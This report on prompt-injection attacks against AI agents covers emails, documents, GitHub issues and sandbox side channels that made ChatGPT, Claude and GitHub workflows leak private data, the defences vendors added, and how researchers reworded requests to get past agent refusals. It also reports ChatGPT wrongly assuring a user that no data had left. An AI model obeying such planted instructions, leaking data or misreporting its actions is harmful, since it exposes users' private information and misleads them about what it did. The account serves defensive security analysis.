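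To protect AskTheCode's users, PluginLab had to check who was asking for a token. A confirmation prompt would not have worked, because ChatGPT would have shown it to the attacker. A model that ignored every injection would not have helped either, because the attacker was the one using it, and was typing ordinary requests. Checking token requests would not have protected users of Chat with Code, because the attacker there never needed to have a token.

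## Emails that made ChatGPT leak its user's inbox, 2025 to 2026

In Rehberger's 2023 email demonstration, the instructions came from a web page and the target was the user's mailbox. ChatGPT's later connectors let it read Gmail, Outlook and other accounts directly, so the instructions could now arrive in the same inbox the attacker wanted to steal from. The attacker no longer had to lure anyone to a web page and could instead send an email and wait for the victim to ask ChatGPT about their inbox.

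Between June 2025 and September 2026, two security companies, Radware and Check Point, found several ways to get private data out of ChatGPT without the user noticing. OpenAI blocked each one, but the next attack used a route that the previous fix had not covered.

### ShadowLeak

Deep Research is a ChatGPT mode that OpenAI launched in February 2025. The user asks a question, and an agent spends five to thirty minutes reading websites and documents before it writes a report. Users can also connect it to Gmail so that it researches their email as well as the web. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes how a single email could make the agent leak private data from the user's inbox.

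The test mailbox held a message from a personnel department with an employee's full name and address, and an email from the attacker that looked like routine office correspondence about a restructuring. The attacker's email contained instructions for the agent to find the employee's details and look them up on a service that appeared to belong to the company but was run by the attacker. The agent processes an email's text whatever its colour or size, so a sender can hide such instructions from a human reader, for instance by writing them in white on a white background.

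The user then asked Deep Research to go through the day's emails for anything about a process for new employees. The agent read both messages, took the name and address from one, and followed the instructions in the other by opening the attacker's site with those details in the URL. ChatGPT did not ask for confirmation, and nothing on the screen showed that the request had gone out.

Radware calls this a zero-click attack because the victim never had to open the email or follow a link. But it worked only if the victim had Gmail connected and web browsing switched on, and asked Deep Research about their mail while the attacker's message was among the emails it would read.

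### Why the employer could not see the theft

Many companies inspect their employees' web traffic. A gateway on the company network can block a connection to an unknown site, and monitoring software on a laptop can record it. Both work only if the connection starts from the employee's computer or passes through the company's network.

With Deep Research, the employee's browser communicated only with ChatGPT. OpenAI's servers fetched the email from Google and opened the attacker's site, so the stolen name and address never crossed the employer's network. A company that allowed its staff to use ChatGPT would have seen only ordinary ChatGPT traffic.

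Sending the stolen data from a server differs from attacks such as EchoLeak, against Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which the victim's own software loads an image from an address containing the data. Radware presents this as a departure from earlier research, but the 2023 email attack also sent its data from a server, because the WebPilot plugin opened the attacker's address on ChatGPT's behalf. By 2025, OpenAI's own browsing tool sent the data instead, as part of a product that companies were connecting to work accounts.

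Since December 2023, ChatGPT had checked the addresses of images before displaying them. Radware found no comparable limit on which sites Deep Research could open on its own, which gave the attacker another advantage.

### Early refusals and the 100% success rate

Radware's first emails failed. In one, Radware simply told the agent to send personal data to an outside address, and the agent recognised the request as malicious. In another, Radware claimed that the user had asked for the data to go to an external service, but the agent detected the inconsistency and refused again.

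After that, the researchers found it fairly easy to persuade the agent that the task was legitimate, but harder to get it to act. An attack that uses images only needs the model to write an address into its answer, but here the agent had to open the address itself. At first it marked the address as suspicious and searched for it on the web instead of visiting it. In later attempts it sometimes tried to open the site and failed, or reached the site but left out the personal data. Radware's researchers could see part of the agent's reasoning on screen, which helped them work out what was stopping each attempt. They eventually wrote an email that got past all the safeguards.

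The 100% success rate applies to that final method and excludes the failed attempts before it. It comes from an unstated number of "repeated tests" on one kind of mailbox, with one kind of stolen data and a user request well suited to the attack. The figure is good evidence that a patient attacker could make the attack reliable against Deep Research as it stood in June 2025, but it doesn't measure how often a typical malicious email would have worked. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) quotes much of the same email and reports a 50% success rate with the same user request. The two figures may describe different versions of the email, since Radware wrote several and sent OpenAI a more reliable one the day after its first report.

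Radware reported the attack on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, a company that handles reports of security flaws for OpenAI. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling Radware, and marked it as resolved on 3 September. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack* notes that Radware confirmed the attack no longer worked, but expected that many others were still undiscovered.

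That expectation was reasonable, although Radware also used its report to invite readers to a private trial of its own product for protecting AI agents. Radware recommends stripping hidden text from emails before an agent reads them, but says it is much more effective to monitor the agent's behaviour and block anything that departs from the user's goals. Radware is right that stripping hidden text has limits, because it does nothing about an email whose visible text is persuasive enough. Monitoring is harder to apply, because the agent runs on OpenAI's servers and Radware does not explain how a customer would watch it there.

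### OpenAI's rule about web addresses

ShadowLeak worked because the agent could take a URL from an email and add private data to it. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, OpenAI responded by letting ChatGPT open URLs only exactly as it had received them, so it would refuse to add anything even when told to.

The reason for the rule is that an attacker writes the email before knowing what is in the victim's mailbox, so a web address in it can't already contain the victim's secrets. If ChatGPT never changes the address, the site's owner should learn only that someone opened it.

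OpenAI had also stopped ChatGPT from using memory in a chat where it had already used a connector. Memory is the set of notes that ChatGPT keeps about a user and draws on in later chats, and it is on by default. Without this restriction, an instruction in an email could lead ChatGPT to save a copy of the instruction in memory, where it would remain after the user closed the chat and deleted the email. OpenAI also blocked ChatGPT from opening addresses that an attacker had placed in memory.

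Radware bypassed both the address rule and the separation of memory from connectors with a new attack it named ZombieAgent. It reported the attack on 26 September 2025, less than two months after OpenAI had repaired ShadowLeak. Like ShadowLeak, the basic version began with an email that ChatGPT read when the user asked for anything involving Gmail, and the data left from OpenAI's servers. Radware also tried sending data through images in the user's browser, but found this less reliable and easier to block.

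Bugcrowd reproduced the attack four days after the first report, so the evidence does not come from Radware alone. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, 81 days after the report. That month it also moved connectors from testing to general availability, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. The title's phrase "account takeover" overstates what Radware showed, because the attacker never obtained the victim's login and only steered what ChatGPT did for the victim.

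### An attack that outlasts the chat

A ShadowLeak attack ended when the research task did. The attacker got whatever the agent had found and had to wait for another suitable request to get more. One version of ZombieAgent could continue after the task ended.

The attack started when the victim gave ChatGPT a document from the attacker, perhaps to have it summarised. Instructions in the document led ChatGPT to save new entries in its memory. One entry made ChatGPT carry out the attacker's task before answering each message. Another made it save any sensitive information the victim mentioned, so that later attacks could steal more.

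The attack continued in new chats because ChatGPT uses memory there too. The victim had to make only one mistake, uploading a document from someone else, which people do all the time. To end the attack, the victim would have had to look through ChatGPT's saved memories and recognise that some of them did not belong there.

Attackers could also tamper with ChatGPT's memory. Radware showed that a planted instruction could alter a user's stored medical history, and ChatGPT then gave harmful advice based on the false record. A rule about web addresses could not have prevented this attack, because no data left ChatGPT.

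Tenable, like Radware, found ChatGPT's memory vulnerable. Its report *HackedGPT* describes seven flaws and attack techniques, including ways to steal private information from users' saved memories and to make an attack persist.

### Spreading through address books

ZombieAgent came close to the mailbox-to-mailbox spread that Greshake and colleagues had foreseen. The attacker's email told ChatGPT to collect addresses from recent messages in the inbox and pass them to the attacker's server. The server, not ChatGPT, then automatically sent the same email to each address.

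A victim's recent correspondents are better targets for the attacker than random strangers because they often work at the same company, so one infected mailbox can supply a list of colleagues. The attack spreads further only when a recipient also has ChatGPT connected to their mail and asks it about their inbox. Radware did not report how many mailboxes its tests reached, or what share of people in a real company would meet those conditions. Without the second figure, nobody can tell whether the attack would have spread quickly through an organisation or stopped after one or two people.

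### A stricter check on links

The December 2025 repair took a different approach from the previous one by stopping ChatGPT from opening a link from an email unless the address appeared in a well-known public index or the user had typed it into the chat (Goodin, 2026, *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*).

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check on the web addresses that ChatGPT opens on its own. A separate program with no access to anyone's conversations or accounts explores the public web, much as a search engine does, and records the addresses it finds. ChatGPT can open an address automatically only if the program has already recorded that exact address. Otherwise, ChatGPT has to look for another source, or the user sees a warning that the link may include information from the conversation.

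This test is better than the rule it replaced. The old rule compared an address with what ChatGPT had been given, which in an attack came from the attacker. The new one uses a record made outside the conversation. That record will hardly ever contain an address with a stolen name freshly added, because the program that compiled the record never received the name.

OpenAI considered using a list of trusted websites but decided it would not be enough. Many reputable sites forward visitors to other addresses, so a link can begin at a trusted site and end at an attacker's. A short list would also produce constant warnings, which people learn to click through. The new check will still produce some needless warnings, because many harmless links in emails, such as those to a private document or an order, are unique to one person and will never appear in a public index.

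In March 2026 OpenAI described a related mechanism, Safe Url, which checks whether ChatGPT would send a third party something it had learned in the conversation. If so, it blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for approval. It covers Deep Research's searches and page visits. OpenAI compares the approach to a company capping the refunds its customer service staff can issue, because some customers will lie to them successfully. OpenAI doubts that filters placed in front of an assistant can replace this approach, because recognising a well-written malicious email is about as hard as recognising a lie.

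In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger welcomes OpenAI's openness. OpenAI had not explained how its 2023 image check decided that an address was safe, and he had worked out parts of it by experiment. He also recalls reporting the image problem to Microsoft, which generally stopped Bing Chat from loading such images in May 2023, seven months before OpenAI's first check.

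Neither Radware nor OpenAI considered the problem solved. Pascal Geenens, Radware's head of threat intelligence, told Goodin that guardrails are "a quick fix to stop a specific attack". OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that it viewed prompt injection as a long-term challenge, like the scams that target people. Geenens's description fits the ban on altering addresses well, but it fits the public index less well, because the index blocks a whole family of attacks. However, the index covers only web addresses that ChatGPT opens, and OpenAI does not promise any wider protection.

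### A way out through the code sandbox

ChatGPT can also write and run small programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. The programs run in a container, a closed-off environment on OpenAI's servers that is supposed to have no direct connection to the internet. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (30 March 2026) showed that data could leave the container.

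OpenAI blocked ordinary connections out of the container, but Check Point found that domain name (DNS) lookups could still carry information to an outside server. ChatGPT did not open a web page, so a check on the pages it opened could not detect the leak.

Instead of sending an email, the attacker in this case had to get the victim to paste in a prompt the attacker had written, perhaps one advertised online as a productivity trick, or to use a custom GPT the attacker had built. In Check Point's demonstration, the GPT posed as a personal doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results and described symptoms, and the attacker's server received the patient's identity and ChatGPT's medical assessment. A GPT's builder normally cannot see users' conversations with it.

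When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not. According to Check Point, the model assumed that its container could not send data out, so it did not recognise the transfer. By contrast, Radware's first emails failed because the agent recognised that it was being asked to send personal data to a stranger. Training a model to refuse such requests gives less protection when the model mistakes a transfer for routine computing, because it then has no reason to refuse. Its assurances to the user are also not evidence that the data stayed private.

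OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem itself. It finished deploying the fix on 20 February 2026, before Check Point published its findings.

### The shared clipboard

Check Point Research published *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, by Alexey Bukhteyev, on 8 September 2026. It describes another route out of the same kind of container, and this time the demonstration took data from a connected Gmail account.

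Programs often depend on packages, which are ready-made software written by other people. A container with no internet access can't download them, so OpenAI supplied them from an internal store that ran on a product called Artifactory. Containers for different ChatGPT accounts couldn't communicate with each other, but they could all reach the store.

The store also let containers attach short notes to the packages. *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts* (Divya, 2026) explains that a container working for one account could write a note that a container working for another account could read. Check Point compared this to a clipboard shared between rooms meant to be sealed off from each other.

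The attack used the clipboard in both directions. According to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026), the first instruction could reach the victim through a pasted prompt, a shared conversation, or a custom GPT with the instruction in its settings.

1. The attacker left a command on the clipboard from their own ChatGPT account.
2. The victim sent an ordinary message. While preparing its answer, ChatGPT also followed the planted instruction and fetched the command.
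3. ChatGPT used the victim's Gmail connection to read the email data that the command asked for.
4. ChatGPT put the data on the clipboard and gave the victim a normal answer.
5. The attacker's ChatGPT account picked up the data.

The attacker did not need the victim's password or a server of their own. The planted instruction did not have to contain the real task, because ChatGPT collected it later. The stolen data moved from one ChatGPT account to the other without crossing the open internet, so neither an employer's gateway nor OpenAI's link check could stop it.

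Check Point calls an assistant in this position a "coerced insider", a term quoted in TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*. The idea is close to Hardy's confused deputy.

OpenAI confirmed that it had taken the internal store out of service, and the channel was closed by the time Check Point published. According to medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026), Check Point says it demonstrated the weakness before the activity that later led to the compromise of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Check Point traces both cases to the same internal service. If so, the weakness had consequences outside a laboratory, although medianet does not link the compromise to the theft of anyone's email.

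Check Point also sells security products, including an AI security range. Its head of research, Eli Smadja, told The Hacker News (2026) after the March finding that people should not "assume AI tools are secure by default". The advice is sensible, but it is also a sales argument. The companies' commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about how urgent they make the danger sound and which remedies they favour. It gives little reason to doubt that the attacks worked, since OpenAI changed its systems in response to Radware's reports and confirmed both of Check Point's findings.

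In November 2026, after the store was closed, The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported a flaw, since patched, that let chat data leak even in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode.

### What an approval request would have shown the user

In the clipboard attack, the victim's only clue was a label reading "Talked to Gmail". Divya notes that the label appeared after ChatGPT had read the mailbox, too late for the victim to block it. eSecurity Planet recommends the "Always ask" setting for connected apps.

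That setting works better against some of these attacks than others. An approval request helps when it looks out of place to the user, given what they were doing.

| Attack | What the user had asked for | How a request to read Gmail would look | How the data left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehberger's email attack, 2023 | A web page | Out of place | A page request through WebPilot |
| ShadowLeak | Research on the day's emails | Expected | A page request from OpenAI's servers |
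| ZombieAgent, email version | Any task involving Gmail | Expected | Page requests from OpenAI's servers |
| Shared clipboard | Something unrelated to email | Out of place | A note in OpenAI's internal store |

Like Zapier's confirmations, a request for permission to read Gmail can alert a user who asked for something else. A user who has just asked for a report on their inbox will approve it without thinking, and should, because they want ChatGPT to read their email. In ShadowLeak and the email version of ZombieAgent, the only step the user had not asked for was sending data out, so a warning had to come at that step. OpenAI has since added one there.

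Users can also reduce the chance that an agent reads the attacker's text. OpenAI advises them to limit an agent's access to the data a task needs, and to give explicit instructions rather than broad ones about reviewing their email, though it concedes that this may not prevent every attack. In its test, Radware used a very broad request, asking the agent to check every source that might be relevant. Narrowing the request by subject would not have helped much, because the attacker had written the email to look like a personnel matter. Limiting it to messages from a named colleague would probably have kept the agent from reading the email.

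## Public GitHub issues that made agents leak private repositories, 2025 to 2026

An email has to reach the victim's mailbox before it can steer an assistant, but anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue on a public project. Many programmers keep public and private repositories under one account, so an agent working for them may read a stranger's issue with one tool call and private code with the next.

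The attacker can also collect the leaked data from the public repository, since everyone can read what the agent writes there. The agent does not have to open a web address or load an image, so a link check like the one OpenAI built for ChatGPT would not catch the leak. CamoLeak, a later attack on GitHub's Copilot Chat, did rely on loading images to get private code out.

### An issue in a Pac-Man project

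In May 2025, Milanta and Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, showed in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) that a public GitHub issue could make an AI assistant leak data from private repositories. The assistant used GitHub's official MCP server, which lets it list issues, read files and propose changes in its user's repositories. Their test account had one public repository, containing a simple Pac-Man game, and several private ones.

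1. A stranger opens an issue in the public repository. It passes for a friendly suggestion about the project but contains instructions for an agent.
2. The owner asks Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop app, to look at the project's open issues.
3. Claude lists the issues through the MCP server, and the stranger's text enters the context window.
4. Claude follows the text and reads the owner's private repositories. The MCP server uses the same token for this as it did for the issues.
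5. Claude opens a pull request, a proposed change to the project, and puts what it found in the proposal.

The pull request disclosed:

- the names of private repositories, including one called Jupiter Star
- the owner's plan to move to South America
- the owner's salary

Pull requests let someone review a change before it becomes part of the project, but that review does not stop private information in the change from leaking. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, everyone could already read the private information in the pull request, even though it never reached the project's own files.

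The researchers published the full record of the session, so others can check each tool call. The model was Claude 4 Opus, which Anthropic had recently released. They describe their injection as relatively simple and say that many off-the-shelf injection detectors fail to catch it. They did not report how many attempts they made, so the session is good evidence that a well-trained model could fall for a simple attack, but not of how often it would.

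### Ordinary tool calls in a harmful order

Milanta and Beurer-Kellner call this a toxic agent flow, meaning an indirect prompt injection that sets off a harmful sequence of tool calls. The owner might ordinarily ask Claude to list issues, read a private file or open a pull request, but combining these actions on a stranger's instructions is harmful.

Security researchers already knew about tool poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the tools an MCP server offers. Users can reduce that risk by installing only tools they trust, but every tool in the Pac-Man attack was genuine and came from GitHub. Invariant found the vulnerability with a scanner it had built to search for dangerous combinations of tools, because checking each tool separately would not have revealed it.

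Other code hosts have had similar vulnerabilities. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner mention that Legit Security had recently reported one in GitLab Duo, GitLab's AI assistant. In July 2026, Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, reported another in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing code and projects. Hidden instructions can lead a coding agent to access sensitive data using the developer's permissions.

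### The argument over who was at fault

Milanta and Beurer-Kellner blamed the architecture, which gives one agent both text from strangers and the owner's full access. They wrote that the MCP server's code had no flaw and that GitHub alone could not fix the problem by changing its server.

Many programmers who discussed the attack on Hacker News blamed the owner. GitHub offers fine-grained tokens, which an owner can restrict to a single repository. If the MCP server had held a token for only the Pac-Man repository, GitHub would have refused the request in step 4, even if Claude had followed the issue's instructions. One commenter compared the finding to most of the security reports their company receives, which explain at length that someone who takes over X can do whatever X is allowed to do.

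Another asked how this could count as an exploit when the user had granted the access. That objection goes too far because, as a reply pointed out, the attacker is a stranger and the owner gave them no access.

Beurer-Kellner joined the discussion and agreed that overly broad tokens were part of the problem. The researchers' post also advises users to give an agent access only to the repositories it needs. But Beurer-Kellner argued that people want a general agent they don't have to unlock for each repository, so they give it a broad token and trust the model.

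One commenter could easily imagine a programmer looking at GitHub's 20 to 30 separate permissions, giving up, and creating an old-style token that never expires and gives access to everything. Another replied that this had happened to them and was a constant worry. A third objected that difficult settings are no excuse for creating keys with unlimited access.

Claude Desktop asks the user by default before each tool call, but Invariant's researchers write that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* calls this confirmation fatigue, because approval protects users only if they check the details of every call. An attentive owner would have had a fair chance of noticing the attack, since a request to open a private repository looks odd to someone who asked about public issues. The pull request would have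 looked more natural, because programmers often answer an issue with one, and the owner would have had to read its contents to notice the salary.

The critics are right that a token limited to one repository would have stopped this attack. GitHub enforces that limit itself, so it holds even when the model is completely fooled. But blaming careless owners doesn't help someone who has to work on a public library and a private product at the same time, and it doesn't explain why a limited token should be so much more trouble to use than a broad one.

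Invariant claimed that GitHub could not fix the problem alone. That is true of a complete fix, but GitHub could still address part of the problem. A commenter pointed out that the MCP server, not Claude, holds the token, so GitHub could make the server ask the owner before writing to a public repository. GitHub later added other protections to the server.

### One repository per session

Invariant's main technical remedy keeps the broad token but restricts what the agent can do with it during a session. A program between the agent and the MCP server compares each tool call with the earlier ones and blocks the call if it names a different repository or owner from the one the agent has already used.

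In the Pac-Man attack, Claude's first call lists the issues in the public repository. After that, Claude can read the game's code, comment on issues and open pull requests in that repository. When Claude follows the planted issue's instructions and tries to read a private repository, the program blocks the call, so Claude has no private data to put in the pull request.

The rule also applies when the owner starts with a private repository. The agent then has private code in its context window, but it cannot read the public issues or write to the public project. It therefore cannot publish the private code in another repository.

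Limiting an agent to one repository per session prevents any task that spans two. An agent could not fix a bug in a public library and then update the private product that depends on it. The owner would have to start a second session and explain the task again. The researchers write that the agent keeps full functionality "within authorized boundaries", which is true only because they draw the boundary around a single repository. The rule also stops an agent from comparing two public projects, where there is no secret to leak.

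The rule also leaves gaps. It compares only GitHub calls, so an assistant also connected to a mailbox could still copy an email into the one permitted repository through a pull request. A search across all of a user's repositories names no single repository, so it would need its own rule. This gap matters because the leak included the names of private projects. Controls that track where each piece of data came from can be more precise, but they are harder to build.

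A user can also limit each session to one repository without extra software, by giving the session a token that works only for that repository. Invariant's version is more convenient because the session's first GitHub call sets the limit. However, it runs on Guardrails, a product Invariant was promoting in the same post. DevClass cautions that such tools are not a complete fix.

### Why a scan for keys misses a salary

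In August 2025, GitHub announced that its hosted MCP server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for exposed secrets, such as tokens, keys and other credentials. If the scan finds one, the server blocks the call and gives the user a link to allow it anyway. GitHub presented this partly as a defence against prompt injection, since an attacker can use an issue to instruct an agent to paste a key into a public comment.

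The scan can find keys because many services give all their keys the same first few letters and a fixed length, so software can recognise one in any text, whatever its source. Salaries have no such pattern, and a sentence about moving to South America looks the same in a private note as in a public blog. Programmers also expect to see source code in a pull request. To stop such details and code from leaking, the server would need a record that they came from a private repository.

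The scan would therefore have let Invariant's pull request through unchanged. GitHub acknowledged in the announcement that the feature would not stop leaks of data other than secrets, and recommended tokens with as few permissions as possible. The scan is still useful because a thief can use a stolen key immediately, perhaps to get into systems outside GitHub. In May 2026, GitHub also made scanning generally available to coding agents, which lets them check new code for keys before committing it. That should leave fewer keys in repositories for a hijacked agent to find.

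GitHub (2025) introduced lockdown mode that December. It acts earlier, showing the agent only content from people with push access, meaning those who may change the repository's code. If the agent asks for an issue from anyone else, the server returns an error. This would have stopped the Pac-Man attack at step 3, before Claude read the attacker's instructions.

But the owner in that attack had asked Claude to look at the open issues, and strangers write most of the issues on a popular public project. DevClass called an early proposal for such a filter "interesting but crude" because it would remove many useful contributions along with the malicious ones. Users of the hosted MCP server must also turn on lockdown mode.

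### GitLost, where nobody was at the keyboard

The attack in Invariant's demonstration required the owner to ask Claude a question. In February 2026, GitHub began previewing Agentic Workflows, which start an AI agent automatically when something happens in a repository. A team writes instructions in plain English, and GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for automated jobs, runs an agent such as Claude or Copilot to carry them out.

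On 6 July 2026, Levi, in *GitLost*, described how researchers at the security company Noma Security had made such a workflow publish a file from a private repository. The workflow had four settings that together made this possible:

- It started whenever someone assigned an issue to a person.
- The agent read the issue's title and body.
- The agent could post a comment in reply.
- The agent could read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones.

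With only the first three settings, this would be a harmless helper that answers bug reports. The fourth gave it something to leak.

The researchers opened an issue in a public repository that looked like a colleague's follow-up to a customer meeting. Its requests included one for the contents of a file in a private repository. The agent fetched the README files (project introductions) from both the public and the private repository and posted them in a public comment on the issue. GitHub had guardrails against this, but Noma got past them by rewording the request.

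MCP Directory's *GitLost* reproduces the workflow's public reply, which shows that the private README contained only a title and one short line. According to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), Noma used its own repositories, not those of a real organisation. The attack would work the same way on sensitive files, since the agent could have posted any other file it had permission to read. Noma also left the issue and the record of the workflow's run online, which makes the demonstration easier to check than most.

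Published accounts differ on which guardrail Noma got past by rewording its request. Expert Insights reports that Copilot itself refused the original request and accepted the reworded one. MCP Directory attributes the failure to a separate GitHub program that checks the agent's proposed output. It also found Claude Opus 4.6 listed as the model in the workflow's files. The files are better evidence of which model ran, but they don't show which guardrail failed.

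### How the comment passed GitHub's other checks

GitHub had designed Agentic Workflows with hijacked agents in mind. Its *Under the hood* (2026), published four months before GitLost, assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't. The agent runs in an isolated container with restricted internet access. The GitHub token stays in a separate container, so the agent can use it but not see it.

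The agent also cannot write to GitHub directly. It drafts comments and pull requests, and other software examines them after it finishes. That software checks whether the team has allowed this kind of action and whether the agent has exceeded its quota, then moderates the content and removes secrets and unwanted web addresses.

Noma's leak satisfied all of these rules. The team had allowed comments, and the agent posted one. The comment contained no key, and it needed no web address because the comment itself carried the data out. Hiding the token from the agent did not help either, because the attacker wanted a file that the agent could fetch without seeing the token. MCP Directory examined the workflow's configuration and found that it limited the kinds of action the agent could take but did not check whether the comment contained text from another repository.

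GitHub had identified this gap. In March it promised controls that would consider whether a repository was public or private. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, posted by GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, before Noma published, says the new filter "cannot prevent leaks across repos". The group says the system labels data from private repositories and tracks it during a run, but does not yet stop it from going somewhere public.

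GitHub's documentation also said that lockdown mode would switch on automatically for workflows in public repositories, and that this would stop them from using a token's access to private repositories. Noma's workflow ran in a public repository and read a private one. GitHub's assurance was therefore wrong unless Noma had turned the protection off, and MCP Directory lists GitHub's filtering among the defences active at the time.

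The filter also raises a question about Noma's attack, which Levi claimed anyone could carry out. According to GitHub, a workflow in a public repository by default receives only content that comes from owners, members and collaborators or that one of them has approved. A stranger's issue should not pass this filter, though an issue from an account with rights in the test repository would. A stranger's issue would also pass if the team had lowered the filter, which it would have to do if it wanted an agent to answer the public's bug reports. Levi's claim therefore holds for workflows that admit strangers' issues, and less clearly for those with the default filter.

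### The same dispute, and GitHub's response

Developers responded to GitLost much as they had to Invariant's attack. MCP Directory quotes several who wrote on Noma's test issue that the researchers had created a token with access to private repositories, given it to an agent that reads public issues, and then blamed GitHub.

According to GitHub's documentation, the token that GitHub Actions supplies by default cannot reach other repositories. The workflow's declared permissions allowed the agent only to read the repository it ran in. The extra access came from a broader token that someone had set up separately.

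MCP Directory replies that any demonstration has to create the conditions it tests, and that the useful question is how many organisations have a similar set-up. That is the right question, but nobody has published an answer. MCP Directory guesses "more than zero", reasoning that one token for a whole organisation is more convenient than one for each repository.

The case for broad access is weaker here than it was in 2025, when the owner of the Pac-Man repository might have wanted Claude to work on private code later in the same conversation. A workflow that answers strangers in public seldom needs to read private files, and a team that thinks its workflow does should expect the answers to contain some of what the agent has read. In InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the technology executive Vijendra Malhotra advises treating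 everything in private repositories that an agent can read as "one well-crafted issue away from public".

A month earlier, on 11 June, GitHub had announced that teams no longer had to create and store a personal token to run Agentic Workflows, because the workflows could now use the built-in one. It cited the security risks of managing long-lived tokens. Teams that use only the built-in token are not exposed to GitLost, but those that want their agent to work across repositories still need a token with broader access.

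GitHub did little in direct response to GitLost. Noma had told GitHub about the problem and published with its knowledge, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026). The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that there was no fix in code. Noma had suggested a warning in the documentation about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub had not added it and did not reply to questions from The Register, a technology news site. Callahan (2026), in *GitLost*, writes instead that GitHub updated its documentation to describe the vulnerable set-up, but does not identify the page that changed. The Next Web's account is more credible because it specifies what Noma proposed and which news site GitHub did not answer.

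### What changes when no person is involved

Invariant's attack depended on the owner asking about the issues and gave the owner a chance to refuse each tool call, whereas Noma's needed only the workflow to start, which happened when the issue was assigned. Strangers cannot normally assign issues on someone else's project, so the assignment had to come from inside. Levi writes that an automated rule assigned the issue, while MCP Directory reports that the researchers did it themselves. A project that automatically assigns new issues would start the workflow for the attacker. Levi also found that the attack worked with workflows that start on other events.

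An unattended agent also has no user request to compare its actions against. Claude clearly departed from what the Pac-Man owner had asked for when it opened a private repository. Noma's workflow was meant to read issues and respond to them, so responding to one was not a clear departure from its task. A commenter quoted by InfoQ argues that this is why the fix for SQL injection cannot work here, since people who file issues are supposed to be telling the agent what they want.

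If a stranger's text is a legitimate request, the agent should answer it with only the stranger's permissions. Another developer, quoted by MCP Directory, proposed this rule because the agent is only a different way of using the same website. Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy was similar. Under this rule, the agent in Noma's workflow could have read only public repositories when it answered a public issue, so the request for the private file would have failed regardless of its wording.

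Attackers can also experiment more easily on an unattended agent. Levi tried several variations of the request before one worked. An attacker can see from the agent's public replies which attempts failed, whereas Invariant's attacker might wait weeks for a single try. A Hacker News commenter noted in 2025 that an attack on one company's agent will usually work on another company's copy of the same model. An attacker could therefore also practise in a private test project and leave no trace. Failed attempts on a real project leave public issues that maintainers might notice.

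Unattended agents can do more dangerous things than post a comment. *GitInject* (2026) studies automated code review, in which an outsider's contribution can start the agent without a maintainer's approval. These agents hold a token for the repository and can run commands on the machine that runs the job. Microsoft (2026) found that Claude Code Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent in such jobs, could read the job's Anthropic API key and possibly other credentials. Anthropic fixed this after Microsoft reported it. Microsoft advises treating any AI workflow that reads untrusted GitHub content as high-risk if it can also access secrets, read files or communicate externally.

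Teams can require human approval at two points. A maintainer can approve an issue before the agent reads it, which GitHub's filter allows with a label or a thumbs-up. A maintainer can also approve the agent's comment before it appears, as MCP Directory recommends for any workflow that outsiders can reach. GitHub already holds each comment until the agent has finished, so the maintainer could review it then.

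Approving the comment is the stronger check against a leak, because the maintainer sees exactly what is about to become public, although they still have to recognise it as private. Approving the issue takes less effort, but a maintainer may approve a message that looks routine, as Noma's did. Both reduce the convenience GitHub advertises, of a team waking up to find the work already done.

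## Leaks through images and links in Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot Chat

Noma's GitHub agent could publish a private file because its team had allowed it to post comments. An assistant that can't post, send or change anything may still leak data if the window showing its answers loads pictures from the web, as ChatGPT's did in 2023. A link in the answer can leak data too if the user clicks it.

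Researchers have since used links and images to extract email from Microsoft 365 Copilot and source code from GitHub Copilot Chat. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's email and documents, and GitHub Copilot Chat answers programmers' questions on GitHub.

### How a picture's address carries data

Most chatbots write their answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and pictures. To show a picture, the model writes its web address in this notation and the chat window does the rest. Suppose a user's notes contain the harmless phrase "blue teapot", and a stranger's text has led the model to end its answer with a picture at this invented address:

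`pictures.example/dot.png?note=blue-teapot`

1. The chat window finds the picture in the answer, and the user's browser asks the server at pictures.example for it.
2. The browser's request contains the whole address, including the words after the question mark.
3. The server records the request and sends back a picture, which can be a single transparent dot.

The attacker then reads "blue-teapot" in the server's log. This requires no special equipment because, as OpenAI points out, websites commonly log the addresses people request. In a real attack, the text after the question mark might be a login code or a line from a contract.

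The model only wrote text, and the browser sent the data while displaying it. Because the model never called a tool, a setting that requires approval for each tool call would not have made the assistant ask the user at this point. The data left from the user's own computer, whereas in ShadowLeak it left from OpenAI's servers.

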